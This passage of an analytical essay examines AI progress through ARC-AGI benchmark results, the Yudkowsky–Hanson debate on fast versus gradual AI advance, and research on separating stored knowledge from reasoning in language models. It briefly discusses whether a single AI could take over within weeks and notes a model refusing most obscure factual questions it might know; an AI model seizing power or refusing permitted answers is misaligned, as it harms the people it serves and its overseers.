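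OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it produced a sixth as much output. The official set-up had discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time. The result shows how much run-time procedure matters, but preserving a model's reasoning is not much of an insight into learning. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the change restored the conditions they were trained for.

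Some set-ups contain much more human ingenuity. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had existing models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Their system reached 99% on the public games without changing the models' weights. This large gain came from method alone, but a method built for a test can contain its designers' knowledge of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an experiment in which researchers built set-ups around three public games and then tried them on others. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one of the other games, but stayed at 0% on another. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, but not set-ups that include knowledge of the benchmark.

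The rise on the standard set-up from 0.5% in March to 70.3% or more in November is harder to interpret because the models themselves changed. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, so it would roughly triple in eight months, which seems too little to explain the rise by itself. The scoring exaggerates the improvement because it squares efficiency and gives no credit for an unfinished level. Better algorithms plausibly explain part of the rise, but outsiders can't tell how much. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) sees the compact symbolic notes that the model writes about each game as support for a kind of AI he has long advocated. He also complains that scientists know little about how the system works.

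Training data could also account for some of the rise. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer can get round a reasoning test. A model generates similar tasks and solves them, a checker confirms the answers, and the model trains on the successful reasoning. After millions of tasks, it has seen close matches for almost anything the test could contain. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with the first two ARC tests. When Gemini 3 Deep Think was given a puzzle as numbers, it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the colours ARC uses, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the test's name.

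To make this harder, the foundation designed ARC-AGI-3's private games to differ from the public ones. Even so, the score counts only the actions a model takes inside a game, not what it learned in training. By Chollet's definition, a model that had practised on a million similar games would deserve less credit than a person who had never seen one, but both would get the same score for the same number of moves.

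Very small systems are stronger evidence for algorithms, since they have little compute or stored knowledge to draw on. The Tiny Recursive Model, a winner in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, has about 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises its own answer. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which learns from the puzzle in front of it with no pretraining or outside data, scored 20–34% and 4% on the same two benchmarks. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network and scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. A well-chosen method can evidently replace a lot of hardware on this kind of puzzle. However, these systems are specialised, and none comes near the 95.8% that GPT-6.2 Astra scored on ARC-AGI-2.

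The ARC Prize contest limits the hardware that entries can use, so bigger machines at run time cannot explain why the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 with four modest graphics processors and 76% on ARC-AGI-3 with one larger processor. Independent agents wrote and tested programs, and kept files of the rules they had confirmed or ruled out. Other gains came from compressing the model, managing its memory and training it on records of earlier attempts. Frieder credits the combination rather than any single component, which looks closer to Hanson's thousands of small insights than to Yudkowsky's few large ones. However, the system started from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model already pretrained on far larger machines.

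## The case that accumulated knowledge drives progress

In 1987 the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued that a program can do a complex task well only if it knows a great deal about the world it works in. They did not think search and reasoning alone would be enough. They expected machines to acquire knowledge in three stages. First, people would enter it by hand. Then a program that knew enough to understand ordinary text could learn much faster by reading. Finally, once it had caught up with human knowledge, it would have to make its own discoveries.

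Lenat had reached this view partly through a program called EURISKO. As Wolfram explains in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, EURISKO worked with heuristics, rules of thumb for guessing where a solution lies without trying every possibility. Some of its heuristics were for inventing new heuristics, so in principle it could improve its own methods. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. Lenat concluded from EURISKO that AI researchers focused too much on architecture. He thought programs learned slowly because they had so little knowledge, and that researchers kept starting from nothing instead of adding to a common stock of it.

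### Cyc

Lenat began building that stock of knowledge in 1984 with Cyc, a project to write down common sense as statements of logic. Cyc became one of the main projects at MCC, a consortium of industry and government in Austin, Texas, where Lenat could hire scores of people for work that seemed likely to take a few thousand person-years.

Wolfram gives an example of a problem that should have suited Cyc. If Mary has seven marbles and three roll down a drain, how many are left? The subtraction is trivial, but solving the problem also requires knowing that marbles that fall down a drain are usually gone. Wolfram's software could solve almost any equation but could not turn such a story into one. He repeatedly suggested that Cyc might do it, but the two teams never tried.

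Lenat's company, Cycorp, kept Cyc going for decades, and by its own count the database holds 25 million statements. But Cyc never reached the second stage, in which it would learn by reading. Hanson defended the project in 2008, but three years later he admitted that Cyc still did not learn fast and suggested that it had too little content or the wrong kind.

Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a meaningless symbol and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess just as well, because all it needs for a bishop is the rule for how the piece moves. In Cyc, the statement that Bob works as an engineer would become a link between three arbitrary symbols, and Yudkowsky thought almost nothing would be left. However, a language model also receives its tokens as arbitrary numbers, and has to learn from their use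 how they relate to one another. The amount of data may explain more of the difference between Cyc and language models. If each of Cyc's statements is worth about ten tokens, the whole database comes to 250 million tokens, and Chinchilla was trained on 5,600 times as much.

### Hanson's many small pieces

Hanson turned Lenat's lesson into a general forecast in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011). He expected the abilities of superintelligent machines to come "mainly" from "vast mental content and computational resources", and only in small part from new architecture. He argued that to take over within weeks, a single AI would need an insight so powerful that it could start out knowing almost nothing and soon know more than the rest of the world combined.

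Hanson gave several reasons for thinking such insights are rare. Research on innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Improvements that apply widely are rarer, and usually need many small ones to support them. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so an insight into intelligence in general would have to apply more widely than almost any other. Older AI researchers tended to see new architectures as rearrangements of old ones. Recent successes had come when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods more vigorously, or when a team combined many contributions, as IBM did with Watson, its quiz-playing program.

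If useful knowledge comes in small pieces, no single project can easily collect it all. A laboratory ten times as productive as each of its hundred rivals would still discover only a tenth as much as they do together. If the rivals share their results, the laboratory has good reason to trade with them. Hanson therefore expected progress to be gradual and spread across the economy. But his evidence comes from human inventors, who, as Yudkowsky pointed out, could not redesign their own brains.

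### Brains or culture

Human history is the main evidence that stored knowledge can matter more than individual brainpower. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made this case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). People can live in the Arctic and in the Australian desert because each generation learns skills from the last and adds to them, often without understanding why they work. When the explorers Burke and Wills ran short of food in Australia in 1861, they copied the local people by eating a fern called nardoo, but did not fully follow the local method of preparing it, and both died. The local people did not need better brains than the explorers to live there comfortably, because they had inherited a method.

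Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the most important differences between humans and chimpanzees today are symbolic language and technology that each generation improves. Human brains are about three times as large, but chimpanzees do better on some tests of working memory. Language and technology developed mostly after the first humans appeared. Early humans could presumably have learned mathematics, but they had nobody to teach them. Some people who lived over 20,000 years ago may even have had brains 15–20% larger than today's average, so bigger brains cannot explain what humanity has achieved since.

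Yudkowsky thought the gap between humans and chimpanzees showed the power of brains. He argued that nobody can teach a chimpanzee to be a scientist, and that humans overtook species that had existed for millions of years longer because human brains could produce the necessary knowledge. Hanson replied that culture brings only minor benefits below a threshold, and that chimpanzees, which pass on only a few habits, are below it. Language let humans pass on what they knew more precisely, and free hands gave them more uses for it. He added that the first humans could not immediately support a larger population, but the population they could support began to grow faster, as happened again with farming and industry.

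Brains and culture must both matter, since chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn to talk and humans without teachers do not reinvent physics. But the forecast depends on which matters more. If a fairly small change in brain design produced most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, a small change in an AI's design might open a similar gap between that AI and everyone else. If culture produced most of it, an AI trained on humanity's writing already has the main advantage, and further gains require new discoveries.

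Vinding goes further and argues that nobody can repeat the step from chimpanzees to modern humans, because moving from no physics at all to today's physics is a larger change than any later refinement. Whether this is right depends on how much remains to be discovered, which is hard to judge. Hanson's threshold also makes gradual progress less certain than he suggests. AI systems might gain little from exchanging discoveries until they could do it well enough, and then improve very quickly. Progress would then be sudden, even though many systems would share it.

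### Vinding's two models of growth

Vinding also describes the disagreement as two models of economic growth. In Model 1, people's thinking ability is by far the main limit on technology. When AI surpasses it, growth explodes, and the economy may double in months or weeks. In Model 2, thinking is one of many limits, along with energy, instruments and manufacturing. AI overtakes people at one task after another, and growth continues roughly as before.

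Vinding prefers Model 2. Computers have been far better than people at calculation for decades, and researchers use them to develop new technology, but world economic growth fell from over 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. This is only weak evidence against Model 1. Suppose a research project has ten steps that each take a person a day. If computers do nine of them instantly, the project still takes a day because a person has to do the tenth. Automating that step too would remove the delay. The two models therefore look much alike until AI can do nearly everything.

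Chess provides another argument for gradual change. A beginner has a rating of about 300, Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882, and Vinding cites an estimate of about 3,600 for perfect play, so most of the scale lies within the human range. Computers needed more than four decades, and a millionfold increase in computing power, to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion. If other abilities are like chess, AI should take a long time to pass through the human range. On ARC-AGI-3, however, AI went from scoring under 1% to beating the median person on most levels in six months.

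### The 2008 debate in the light of language models

Language models learn from a large share of everything people have written, and their developers have found no way to build them without it. Hanson was right that content would be vital, but in 2008 he expected programs to use Cyc's tidy database well before they could use ordinary human writing. Language models learned from ordinary writing instead and did not need Cyc. Wolfram suspects that these models could now generate a great many of the statements that Cyc's staff wrote by hand. In Lenat and Feigenbaum's terms, machines reached the reading stage without finishing the first stage.

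The debate covered several other questions on which there is now some evidence.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AIs share what they learn? | Only with difficulty, because their designs differ | Yes, as designs become standard | Mostly favours Hanson |
| How much hardware does a human-level mind need? | Perhaps only a 2008 desktop computer | Large amounts | Favours Hanson so far |
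| How many insights are missing? | About ten, or even one or two | Thousands of small ones | Unclear |

Most leading models now use the transformer, so an improvement found in one laboratory usually works in another. Sharing knowledge between models is harder. Developers can sometimes average the weights of two models, but this generally works only if both started from the same trained model. More often they train one model on another's answers. On hardware, someone who believed Yudkowsky in 2008 would have been badly surprised by the following decade. Yudkowsky could say that researchers needed huge computers only because nobody was clever enough to do without them, and that may be true.

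The number of insights is hard to settle because it depends on what counts as an insight. A laboratory may make hundreds of small changes between two models, while the design both models share can still be described in a few pages.

### Short programs and large weights

The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, which can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, has about 600 lines of code, or 30 kilobytes. The model it produces has 124 million parameters, which at two bytes each take up about 250 megabytes, over 8,000 times as much as the code. The code also relies on general software libraries, but those contain mathematics and instructions for the chips, not facts about the world.

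A leading laboratory has far more code than this, but its weights are larger too. The 1.1 trillion parameters of Kimi K2 Thinking take up 550 gigabytes even at half a byte each. If all the code behind the model took up 100 megabytes, the weights would be 5,500 times as large.

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each of which takes two bits to specify, so the instructions for a whole body fit into about 750 megabytes. The part that describes how to learn must be smaller still. An adult's vocabulary, skills and memories come from outside the genome.

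These sizes partly support both sides. Nearly all the information in a language model is learned content, as Hanson would expect. But a short, very general program extracted that content from text without anyone having to write it in, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. The sizes do not show which part was harder to develop. Researchers may spend years finding a few lines of code, while a training run produces the weights in weeks or months.

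### How a system learns from its own discoveries

A system that only reads can learn little beyond what other people already know. Cotton-Barratt's 2025 essay describes how a system can go further through what he calls the knowledge production loop. The system uses what it knows to think about a problem, learns something new by thinking or acting, and stores the result, so it has more knowledge to use the next time.

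AlphaGo worked this way, beginning from a database of expert games. AlphaZero, its successor, started with nothing but the rules, which makes the loop easier to follow:

1. A neural network looks at a position and gives each legal move a probability, p. It also predicts the result, v, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
2. A tree search uses these figures to explore what might happen next, and arrives at better probabilities, π.
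3. The program chooses a move using π and plays on against itself until the game ends with an actual result, z.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z.
5. The improved network guides the next search.

Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The sum runs over the legal moves. Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of 10%, and the search raises it to 60%. After training, the network gives the move a probability nearer 60% before any search, so the search can use its time to look further ahead. Training has turned the results of a lot of searching into knowledge that the program can use almost immediately.

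An earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, needed only three days to surpass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, without seeing any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that centuries of human knowledge were no great barrier to an AI. Hanson answered that he had always allowed for narrow tools that make fast progress without such knowledge. Go is a favourable case for learning without human knowledge, since a program can easily play millions of games and the rules always determine who won. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II, where players can't see everything their opponents do, began by imitating human games.

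### AI-written mathematics

Cotton-Barratt judged in 2025 that language models were close to completing the loop. They could already learn from their own successful reasoning but could not yet produce much that was new and useful by the standards of human civilisation. He blamed a lack of clear feedback and the enormous number of possibilities they had to search.

AI has since produced new knowledge in mathematics, which makes that judgement out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI had that month released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s and an algebraic relative of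 P ≠ NP. Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

They also support part of Cotton-Barratt's explanation. A proof checker shows whether a proof is valid as clearly as the end of a game of Go shows who won, so a model can try many arguments and find out which ones work. The number of possible arguments is still enormous, which suggests that the lack of feedback was the more serious obstacle. In medicine, a model might think of a promising treatment in minutes and then wait years for trial results, so we should expect the loop to run much faster in some fields than in others. A new theorem also completes the loop only if later models learn from it, and we can't tell from a published proof how much they will gain.

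### Learning from experience

Most jobs have no proof checker, and people get better at them through practice. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models can also improve through practice, by having them repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. The models have 21 objectives to discover and complete. A model's weights stay fixed, so it can keep what it learns only in its notes or in the condensed record of what it has done. Only the last few playthroughs count, and the rest are practice.

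Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported the first results, in which scores stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs and far below an expert human's score of 20 objectives. Newer models did better than those from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

Much of the trouble came from fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round this way and can play for about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round, which left them fewer than eight rounds a day. They also experimented very little. They kept returning to a few of the 32 broad types of deck, although the best type may score twice as much as the worst.

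This changed within months. According to Epoch AI's page *Benjamin Ou*, about one of the benchmark's researchers, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. Earlier models had used the card without seeing its full potential, but the best human player had found the same trick. In this game, one discovery was worth more than many small ones. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure broader learning.

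To separate learning from initial skill, Epoch AI compares a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it gets only two. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that this difference was around zero or negative at the time of an outside audit in July. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The comparison with people is rough because Epoch AI measures human learning against each player's own first two games, which players knew would not count.

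ARC Prize similarly found that once a leading model understood how a new game in ARC-AGI-3 worked, it generally played these small games about as efficiently as a person. What a model learns in either test disappears from its working memory when the run ends, but anyone can copy its notes to a thousand other agents, which makes the notes more like culture than like one person's experience.

Whether the other agents would benefit is less certain. In July Epoch AI gave the models all the advice that one experienced player could think of, and they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with explicit step-by-step instructions helped more. The early models evidently could not make full use of the general advice they were given.

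## Whether knowledge can be separated from reasoning ability

An AI that could make full use of written advice would need to remember less. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy proposed building such an AI by stripping most of the memory out of a language model and keeping a "cognitive core", made up of the "algorithms for thought", the idea of an experiment, and the ability to look up whatever the model doesn't know. He guessed that a very good core might need only a billion parameters, about a thousandth the size of leading models.

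Karpathy said that a random document from a leading laboratory's pretraining set is mostly rubbish, such as strings of stock symbols, and that a model has to be very large to compress all this data. "Most of that compression is memory work instead of cognitive work," he said. He also thinks a good memory makes it harder to learn general patterns. A language model can sometimes recite a random string after training on it once, whereas people can't, so they have to look for patterns.

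Patel asked why the core should be as large as a billion parameters, when a 20-billion-parameter open model was already much better than the original GPT-4, which he put at over a trillion. Karpathy thought the core might get a little smaller, but conceded that it would have to keep some basic knowledge, because a model that had to look everything up could not reason internally.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, doubts that a model can lose the rest of its knowledge and still reason well. People learn a method of reasoning from concrete examples and can apply it more widely only after using it many times. The examples may be "load-bearing", so a model that loses them also loses the method. Good reasoning might also need many parameters because large models have internal patterns for broad concepts such as "animal", while a small one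 may only have a pattern for "dog".

Whether knowledge can be separated from reasoning ability affects how cheap capable models can become. A reasoning core with a billion parameters would need about 2 billion FLOP per token, compared with 64 billion for Kimi K2 Thinking. At half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up half a gigabyte, compared with Kimi's 550, so it could run all day on a phone. But if reasoning depends on a large stock of remembered cases, a model that small will always reason badly, and users will have to keep paying for larger ones.

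Karpathy himself expected the separation to be difficult. In a 2024 post that the programmer Simon Willison republished, he wrote that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. A worked medical diagnosis, for example, is full of medical facts. He expected models to get larger before they could get smaller, because large models would have to rewrite the data into a cleaner form for small models to learn from.

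### How many facts fit in a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied how much room facts take up by training models on short biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They gave each person a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They drew the facts at random, so they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. A university chosen from 300 takes about 8 bits. The place of work takes none, since it follows from the employer. The six facts together come to about 47 bits per person.

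The models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact came up 1,000 times during training, so one person's details took up about 23 parameters. If each fact came up only 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At the higher rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold

7 billion × 2 bits = 14 billion bits = 1.75 gigabytes.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. The comparison is rough because it assumes that 20.5 billion words contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge each. By the same arithmetic, Karpathy's core could hold at most 250 megabytes of facts, and the same parameters would also have to hold its skills.

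The experiments also support Karpathy's complaint about junk in the data. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text raised this to half. Junk did much less harm when each fact appeared 1,000 times, so it mainly keeps models from storing the rarer facts.

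Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?* At that rate, 7 billion parameters hold about 3.2 gigabytes. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model could learn them only by memorising. Much of the gap probably exists because Morris and colleagues counted every bit that helped to predict a string, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model had learned from varied sentences.

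Morris and colleagues then trained models on ordinary text. The models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With still more text, they memorised less about each passage and learned more about general patterns. This fits Karpathy's idea that a limited memory forces a learner to generalise. The work also shows that today's models have little room to memorise what they read. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has about 0.002 bits of storage per token.

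### Rare facts and the Densing Law

If stored facts need a minimum number of parameters, better training should not let a small model know as much as a large one. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested this with 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't work out. They ask, for example, in what year a minor museum opened, or what a little-known computer scientist works on. (This is not the Li who worked with Allen-Zhu.)

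Li used six models of increasing ability to sort the questions into seven tiers of 200. A question belongs to the third tier, for instance, if a model with 32 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 7 billion does not. The seventh tier is for questions that none of the six could answer. Li then removed 89 questions, mostly because several people or places shared the same name, which left 1,311. A model's score is the average of its accuracy on the seven tiers.

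Li tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line:

score = 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters) + constant

Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 percentage points. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used for each token, which suggests that the facts are spread over all the experts. The fit is good partly because Li sorted the questions by the size of model that could answer them. But across ten models, size was similarly closely related to scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that Li did not sort.

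Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found the same general pattern with a different method. They asked 16 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Model size and the number of published works on a topic explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. Larger models recall more about every topic, and all models recall more about popular ones.

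Li then compared newer and older models of the same size. Newer ones do much better on many tests. According to the Densing Law, a trend proposed by other researchers, capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If this applied to rare facts, scores at a fixed size would rise by 1.29 points a month. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, which is consistent with no improvement.

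Li made the same calculation for other tests, using the developers' published scores. The figure for rare facts differs slightly here because it covers 93 models.

| Test | What it asks for | Models | Points gained per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | Rare facts | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual answers | 10 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | Exam answers in many subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
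| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam answers | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Solutions to graduate-level science problems | 30 | 1.99 |

Models of a given size improved by about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond, while their knowledge of rare facts hardly grew. This is good evidence that developers can improve reasoning without adding knowledge of this kind. It doesn't show that they can do what Karpathy proposes and remove knowledge without harming reasoning. A model might reason well without knowing when obscure bridges opened, but still depend on thousands of common facts that every model in the sample knows.

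The comparison may also exaggerate the gain in reasoning if developers trained newer models on problems like those in GPQA. Knowledge scores can be too low, because a model that declines to answer gets no credit even if it knows the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% and scored much higher overall. If newer open models also decline to answer more often, their scores may somewhat understate what they know.

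### What survived the reanalysis

The first version of Li's paper attracted attention mainly for its estimates of the sizes of closed models, which companies keep secret. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 9.7 trillion parameters. Two outside researchers reran the code and found that it did not match the paper's method. The method subtracts points for wrong answers, even if this takes a tier's score below zero, but the code raised every negative score to zero. This raised small models' scores the most, because they guess more often. The researchers also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion.

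Li has since dropped the penalty for wrong answers and removed the 89 faulty questions. In the latest version, the estimate for GPT-5.5 is about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Li fitted the line to open models, only two of which have a trillion parameters or more, so any estimate above that size is an extrapolation. Li reports that the line fits the open models almost equally well under different penalties, but the estimates for closed models change by a factor of two or three. The method can roughly rank closed models, but it can't determine how large they are.

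The finding about time has held up much better. The outside researchers repeated the calculation with adjustments for each company and each family of models, and with both ways of treating negative scores. The trend always stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero, well short of what the Densing Law predicts. The link between size and rare knowledge also held. The Densing Law may still describe reasoning tests, though perhaps with slower progress than it predicts. Li illustrates it with a 7-billion-parameter model of 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model of 2023. That is a tenfold reduction in size in about three years, while a doubling every 3.5 months would achieve the same reduction in about a year.

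### More parameters or more data

Knowledge and skill also seem to benefit from different uses of training compute. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters. For each amount of compute, they compared larger models trained on less text with smaller models trained on more. The best models for factual questions were larger, and trained on less text, than the best models for programming tasks.

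The training data contained much more factual material than code, which might have caused the difference, so the researchers varied the proportions. Increasing the share of code made a larger model worthwhile for programming too, but when the shares were equal, the best model size was still larger for factual questions than for programming. The researchers suspect that facts are harder to compress than code.

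A developer who wants a small model that reasons well can therefore train it on a lot of text and accept that it will know less. However, Roberts and colleagues used programming as a stand-in for reasoning, and programming also requires remembering things such as the names of library functions. They varied the data mixture only at their smallest compute budget, so the comparison at equal shares may not hold for large models.

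### Removing knowledge from a trained model

Researchers can also delete part of a model's memory and see what it can still do. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this with an open 7-billion-parameter model in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Their method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights change in a particular direction. Changing the weights in a direction that most texts depend on raises the average loss sharply, whereas changing them in a direction that only helps the model recite one passage hardly affects the average.

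They estimated the curvature from about 20 million tokens, then removed the low-curvature directions from parts of three layers. The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised training passages that the model could complete word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. Its effect on other tasks varied widely.

| Type of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
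| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The top two rows look like a cognitive core, since the edited model could still reason and use a text it was given. The edit harmed mathematics more than factual recall, apparently because of the arithmetic. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary from the company that did the work, compares this to people's reliance on memorised multiplication tables.

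Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised particular sums or used narrow, precise mechanisms that the edit also damaged. Either way, a task that most people would call reasoning depended on the same kind of weights as memorised text. This gives Goedecke some support, at least for arithmetic. A calculator would solve the problem for arithmetic, but we don't know how many other skills secretly depend on such weights.

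The edited model was still far from a cognitive core. It kept at least three-quarters of its score on most of the factual tests, and the facts it lost were mainly rare ones. Its accuracy at naming the heads of companies fell by 78%, but it could name countries' largest cities almost as well as before. Its loss on ordinary text also rose, from 2.95 to 3.13. The result shows that a model can still do logic after its rarely used memories are removed, but not that it can do logic without knowledge.

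### Leaving a subject out of training

Developers can also keep knowledge out of a model from the start. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

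On these figures, the model kept about nine-tenths of its score after Moonshot removed the material. It may have worked out attacks from its general understanding of software, which would suggest that good reasoning can replace much specialist knowledge. Or the filter may have missed much of the relevant knowledge, since ordinary manuals and advice on defence describe many of the same weaknesses. In either case, the model still had the rest of its training data about computers, whereas Karpathy's proposal would remove far more than one subject.

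### Reasoning as an aid to memory

The tests discussed so far treat factual recall as a measure of what a model has stored, but recall also depends on how long the model thinks. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) gave simple factual questions to three models whose step-by-step reasoning can be switched on and off. About 90% of the questions in one of their two tests required only a single fact, so there was little to work out. Yet when they sampled up to 100 answers to each question, every model found the right answer to more questions with reasoning on. On one test, the share of questions for which one model found the right answer nearly doubled.

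They found two causes, the first of which is extra computation. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think", repeated until the text was as long as the original. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one test and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. On the first test, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

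The second cause is that stating one fact helps the model recall another. The models' reasoning often listed facts related to the question. Gekhman and colleagues extracted a short list of these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the list to the model with reasoning switched off. The model still gained most of the benefit of reasoning. But false statements in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely.

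This makes it harder to measure knowledge and reasoning separately. Under Cotton-Barratt's definitions, the extra facts a model recalls by thinking count as fluid intelligence, even though they were already in its weights. Switching on reasoning raised scores on Li's test by a fairly small amount, an average of 2.3 points over 30 pairs of models. Thinking can't retrieve a fact that the model never stored, and the gain disappeared on the most obscure questions.

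It also suggests that a cognitive core may have trouble looking up what it needs. Someone who half remembers a related case knows what to search for. A core that has lost most of its knowledge may have fewer such starting points and may not recognise a useful result when it finds one. Nobody has yet measured how much basic knowledge would prevent this.

### Moving memory out of the network

Another approach keeps the knowledge but stores it somewhere cheaper. Most language models have no built-in way to look anything up in their own memory. When a familiar name is spread over several tokens, the first few layers have to work out what it refers to every time it appears. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, from DeepSeek and Peking University, added a large table called Engram to do this job. It works as follows:

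1. At each position, the system takes the last few tokens and uses a fixed formula to turn them into row numbers in the table.
2. It fetches the lists of numbers stored in those rows, which the model learned during training.
3. A small part of the network compares them with the context and gives them a weight between 0 and 1, so that it can ignore entries that don't fit.
4. The weighted result joins the rest of the calculation.

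Looking up a row takes the same small amount of work however large the table is. The researchers compared a 27-billion-parameter model containing such a table with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with the same number of parameters and the same training compute. The table raised scores by 3.4 points on MMLU, a test of knowledge, by 5.0 points on BBH, a set of varied reasoning problems, and by 2.4 points on a mathematics test. On one test of finding items in a long text, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 97.0%.

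The memory table helped reasoning more than it helped knowledge. Cheng and colleagues examined the network and concluded that the table took over routine recall from the early layers, which left more layers for harder work. This supports Karpathy's view that memory work takes up capacity a model could use for thinking.

They also varied the split between the table and the experts while keeping the total size and compute the same. Models did best when the table had 20–25% of the parameters not used for each token. At about 60%, the table replaced more than half of the experts (one model had 46 instead of 106), and the models still did about as well as those with no table. With a larger share they did worse, since the table can't do calculations that depend on context.

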